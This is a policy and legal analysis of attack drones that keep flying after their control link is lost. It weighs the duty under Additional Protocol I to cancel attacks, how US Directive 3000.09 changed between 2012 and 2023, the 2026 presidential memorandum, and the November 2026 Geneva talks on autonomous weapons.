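The comparison weakens when the weapon can follow a moving target. A shell lands near its aim point, while a drone with a lock follows its target. In one minute, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can cover a kilometre and enter a village. The shell would hit the empty road, but the drone may hit the truck beside a row of houses. The pilot therefore knows which vehicle is in danger but, unlike the gunner, doesn't know where the strike will land. This matters less after a lock at 500 metres, because the truck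 can move only about 250 metres in the 15 seconds before impact, though a drone chasing it from behind would take longer to reach it.

A drone that loses the truck behind trees and looks for it again may attack a different vehicle, so the pilot no longer knows for certain which vehicle is in danger. The target is even less certain when a drone searches a whole area. If one of the Ukrainian target grids that Euromaidan Press described were a kilometre on each side, a drone searching it might strike anywhere in an area about 130 times as large as a circle with a 50-metre radius around a shell's aim point. It could also strike anything that enters the grid during the search and looks like a target. The longer the drone searches, the less the officer can predict what it will hit from what was known at launch.

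Unlike a shell, a search drone has software that might recognise a reason to stop, such as people around a vehicle, and end the attack. But the software would have to do this well enough to make up for the larger area and longer time that the drone's search covers, and without published error rates, nobody outside the company or the army can judge whether it does.

The artillery comparison works reasonably well for a drone that has locked on to a truck in an open field from a few hundred metres away. A drone that spends ten minutes searching a public road for trucks is closer to a landmine, which also strikes whatever sets it off after the people who placed it have left, although the drone's battery limits how long it stays dangerous.

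## What law and military policy require when the link is lost

The law of war has no general rule against finishing an attack that nobody can stop. No treaty bans artillery, for example, on the grounds that a shell can't be recalled after firing. But Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expands the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection. The attacker must also do so if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage.

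Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it. The ICRC regards the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The ICRC's version of the rule requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel such an attack.

The article covers only some of the reasons for calling off a strike. A pilot who sees that the marked truck is an ambulance has to turn the drone away. If a family walks up to an army truck, the pilot has to abort only if the expected harm to the family is excessive compared with the value of destroying the truck. A commander's decision to call off a strike falls under the article only if it was made on one of these grounds. An army truck is still a military objective after a government agrees to a ceasefire, so the duty to stop comes from the ceasefire instead.

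### Two readings of the duty to cancel

Britain adopted the narrower reading when it ratified the protocol in 1998, declaring that the duty extends only to those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. A broader reading could outlaw a great deal of ordinary warfare, because artillery crews would break the law, through no fault of their own, whenever civilians appeared in the target area while a shell was in flight.

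Even on this reading, a pilot has duties after the control link fails. If the video still works and shows an ambulance, the pilot must try whatever might stop the drone, such as repeating the abort order or asking nearby troops to switch off a friendly jammer. The pilot must also hold back any second drone meant for the same target.

The broader reading extends the duty to the earlier choice of weapon. Otherwise an army could escape the duty by buying weapons that nobody can cancel. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) supports this reading because it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. An army that loses almost a third of its drones to jamming, as Jajcay's team did, can hardly claim that a lost link was unforeseeable.

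Suppose a commander wants to destroy an army truck parked beside a market 10 kilometres away and has a fibre-optic drone and a radio drone with a target lock. The commander sends the radio drone, jamming cuts its link, and shoppers gather around the truck. The pilot has broken no duty to cancel on the narrower reading, but on the broader one the commander may have broken the law before launch by not choosing the fibre-optic drone, which the pilot could have turned away. The case against the commander is much weaker if the unit has run out of fibre-optic drones, because the other options may then be artillery or no attack.

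The broader reading also has a problem, because the rule on choosing weapons concerns harm to civilians, and keeping control of a weapon matters only insofar as it reduces that harm. If a drone locked onto its target would harm fewer civilians than shells, the rule favours the drone even if nobody can recall it.

The narrower reading fits the wording of Article 57(2)(b) better, since a person can cancel an attack only while it can still be stopped. Even under that reading, planners must consider what might happen during the no-abort interval, because the rule on choosing weapons and the separate ban on launching attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm still apply.

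The length of that interval makes a large difference. If groups of civilians pass the truck at random, on average once every ten minutes, the chance that at least one group arrives during an interval of *t* seconds is:

1 − e^(−t/600)

The chance is 0.7 percent over the 4.5 seconds that follow a lock at 150 metres, about 10 percent over one minute, and 63 percent over ten minutes. A planner might reasonably disregard the first figure but not the last. A strike that is lawful with a short no-abort interval may therefore be unlawful with a long one, even if the target and warhead are the same.

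### The sentence that disappeared from the US directive

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Semi-autonomous weapons are intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), prohibits those on unmanned platforms, such as drones, from selecting and attacking a target that no authorised human has already selected if communications degrade or fail. The department kept the rule's wording when it reissued the directive with administrative changes in 2017.

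The rule forbids a drone to choose a new target after losing its link, but it allows the drone to finish attacking its existing target. A drone locked on a marked truck could therefore continue its attack and still comply with the rule, even though nobody could recall it.

The Department of Defense's 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has no such sentence. It classifies a weapon by its intended "modes of operation" instead. A drone that follows a marked truck while its link works is an autonomous weapon if it is designed to search for its own targets once the link fails. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some defensive and non-lethal weapons from this review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military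 need.

The change is smaller than the missing sentence makes it seem. The 2012 directive also let senior officials approve weapons outside its standard categories, so its rule on lost links was probably not an absolute ban. Under either version of the directive, a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link would normally need approval from senior officials.

The two versions differ more in how they treat mistakes. If a lock jumps to a different truck after the link fails, the drone has done what the 2012 rule required designers to prevent. Under the 2023 version, the drone can still count as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to choose a truck. The jump is treated as a failure that could cause an unintended attack, and designers have to reduce that risk to an "acceptable" level. The 2023 glossary adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by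 never engaging targets".

#### The duty to terminate or ask

Both versions contain the duty that Firlej and Taeihagh noted: a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its commander and operator intended must end it or turn to the operator. The 2012 version required the weapon to "seek" further input before continuing, while the 2023 version requires it to "obtain" that input. A jammed drone that sends a request and gets no reply has arguably sought input but clearly hasn't obtained it. The newer wording therefore makes it clearer that a drone without a link has to stop once this duty applies.

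However, losing the link does not by itself trigger the duty. Suppose an officer authorises an attack on a marked truck inside a certain square within two minutes. If the truck leaves the square after the link fails, the drone must break off. If the truck stays inside and the drone reaches it in time, the attack can go ahead even if a family is now standing beside the truck, unless the officer's limits also cover bystanders. In effect, the directive requires onboard abort logic but lets the people who plan the attack decide most of what triggers an abort.

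It is also unclear whether the commander's intentions at launch or at impact count. If a commander withdraws an attack while the drone is out of contact, the drone will still carry out the attack as ordered at launch. If the intentions at impact counted, no weapon without a link could reliably meet the requirement. Counting the intentions at launch is more workable, but then the requirement would not cover a later decision to recall the drone.

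| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing new targets after link loss | Forbidden by name for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No separate rule; an intended mode of this kind makes the weapon autonomous |
| Finishing an attack on a target selected earlier | Allowed | Allowed |
| Limits that can trigger the duty to terminate | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
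| Alternative to terminating | "Seek" operator input | "Obtain" operator input |
| What testing, training and procedures have to achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon meets these requirements | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |

The 2023 version is therefore stricter on geographical limits and operator input but looser on the degree of certainty required, and it no longer has a separate rule for link loss. Neither version requires that a person be able to stop a weapon in the terminal phase.

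### Categories based on who selects the target

The directive divides weapons mainly by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and home in on a target by itself, provided an operator has selected that target or a specific group containing it. Under the 2023 glossary, a particular formation of tanks counts as such a group but tanks as a class do not, so naming a type of vehicle would not make an area search semi-autonomous.

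The definition of semi-autonomous weapons expressly includes fire-and-forget missiles and weapons that lock on after launch. Crews using these weapons must follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. The definition does not require a communications link, so a weapon that has locked on to a target can count as semi-autonomous even if nobody can recall it.

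Only one category, the "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, depends on the power to stop an attack. It selects targets itself but must be designed to let an operator intervene and end the engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Likely category in 2023 | Does the category require that an operator can stop the attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fibre-optic FPV drone flown by hand | Pilot | Probably outside the directive, as a manually guided munition | No |
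| FPV drone locked on a marked truck | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Javelin missile | Gunner | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that searches a road for any truck | Software | Autonomous | No |
| Base-defence gun that fires at incoming missiles while an operator watches | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Unguided artillery shell | Gun crew | Outside the directive | No |

An attack drone normally needs approval from three senior officials if its software chooses the target, even when a pilot has a reliable way to stop it. It doesn't need that review if a pilot chooses the target, even if nobody can stop the drone during its last minute of flight.

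There is a reasonable case for drawing the line between drones that attack a target the pilot chose and drones that search for their own. The pilot has looked at the truck and judged it to be a target, but nobody has judged what a search drone finds. A general requirement for recall would also cover the Javelin missile and might push soldiers toward less accurate weapons. The case is strongest when the time without contact is short. After a minute or more, the scene may have changed since the pilot judged it, yet the weapon stays in the same category however long contact is lost.

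#### Supervision that depends on a link

The 2023 glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of a weapon "failure". It also says that operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement if a failure occurs. These definitions suggest that a weapon does not qualify as operator-supervised if one jammer can block its only stop command.

This matters more now than it did in 2012. The exemption from senior review then covered supervised weapons that defended manned installations from a fixed position or manned platforms from on board, so the supervisor could often sit nearby and use a cable. The 2023 version also exempts networked defences located away from the installation they protect and weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. Their supervisors may be far away and rely on radio, but the directive doesn't spell out what the weapons should do if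 the radio fails.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 directive incorporates, come closest to a general requirement for an abort function. One of them requires the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. It would clearly cover a drone whose lock has jumped to the wrong truck. But a drone following the right truck toward a group of children is behaving as intended, even though its pilot would want to stop it.

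### A revision that has not appeared

The Trump administration has ordered a new version of the directive. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, this implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

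That order concerned contracts, but it also affects the argument about recall. If lawfulness is the only limit a vendor can insist on, the vendor cannot demand an abort function that the law does not require. On the narrower reading of the duty to cancel, the law often does not require one.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. As of late November, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. A classified annex to the memorandum was due by the same deadline, so some of the new policy may never become public.

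The memorandum doesn't mention lost links, but several of its requirements are relevant to them, and these can conflict. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost both its links. It also requires military AI to be robust, meaning that it maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances, even outside its intended operating conditions. For an attack drone, that could mean finishing the attack despite jamming.

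Another clause orders the government to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which US forces depend. The clause follows a complaint about dependence on single vendors, so the drafters probably had in mind mainly companies that might switch off their software. Read literally, though, it also weighs against drones that stop when they lose their link, because an enemy could disable them by jamming it. Expiring permission would have the same problem to a lesser degree.

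Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement over the use of force. That last concern could include the loss of a chance to abort, if "judgement" covers the decision to stop a strike as well as the decision to launch one. Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. An update could add a recall condition to the semi-autonomous category without changing who counts as having selected the target.

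Congress could also set rules. A Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons for the 2027 defence bill, but both chambers must pass the same text before the bill can be enacted. A law would be harder to undo than a directive. The Pentagon removed the 2012 sentence on lost communications by issuing a new version of its own policy, but only Congress could repeal a law on recall.

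### Ukraine, the Red Cross and the Geneva talks

Ukraine's stated policy is that humans decide on strikes. A pilot who marks a truck has made that decision, so a drone that finishes the attack after jamming cuts its link is consistent with the policy. Drones that search a target grid and the target-selecting systems Ukraine is reportedly testing in Crimea are harder to reconcile with the policy, unless a person approves the target. The policy covers the decision to attack but leaves open whether anyone must be able to reverse it.

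The ICRC goes further in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which calls for effective human supervision and for "timely intervention and deactivation". A weapon without a link can't receive a human order to stop. It could come close to meeting the ICRC's standard by stopping on its own when the link fails, or by being out of contact so briefly that nobody could have intervened in time anyway.

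But the ICRC's call for supervision concerns weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention. That includes drones that search an area for targets, but probably not a drone that follows a truck marked by a pilot, so the call doesn't clearly apply to the most common form of terminal autonomy in Ukraine.

The same issue of definition arises in the UN talks on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines the weapons under discussion much as the ICRC does. A person selects a locked drone's target, and the drone then engages it alone. If the eventual rules apply only to weapons that both select and engage targets on their own, they will not cover this drone, no matter how long it flies after its operator can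 no longer recall it.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. Its supporters could argue that the ban would cover a weapon that can no longer receive orders, because nobody meaningfully controls it. States with such weapons would answer that the pilot exercised control by choosing the target, or that the weapon is not autonomous.

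The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without creating any new duty to keep a weapon recallable or to stop it when its link fails. A group of government experts had agreed beforehand on elements of a possible instrument. The conference gave the group two more years to develop one and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules and again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

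About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. A rule against finishing attacks without a link would therefore need the consent of the United States, whose soldiers have fired Javelins for three decades, and of Russia, whose drone at Zaporizhzhia apparently could not receive orders.
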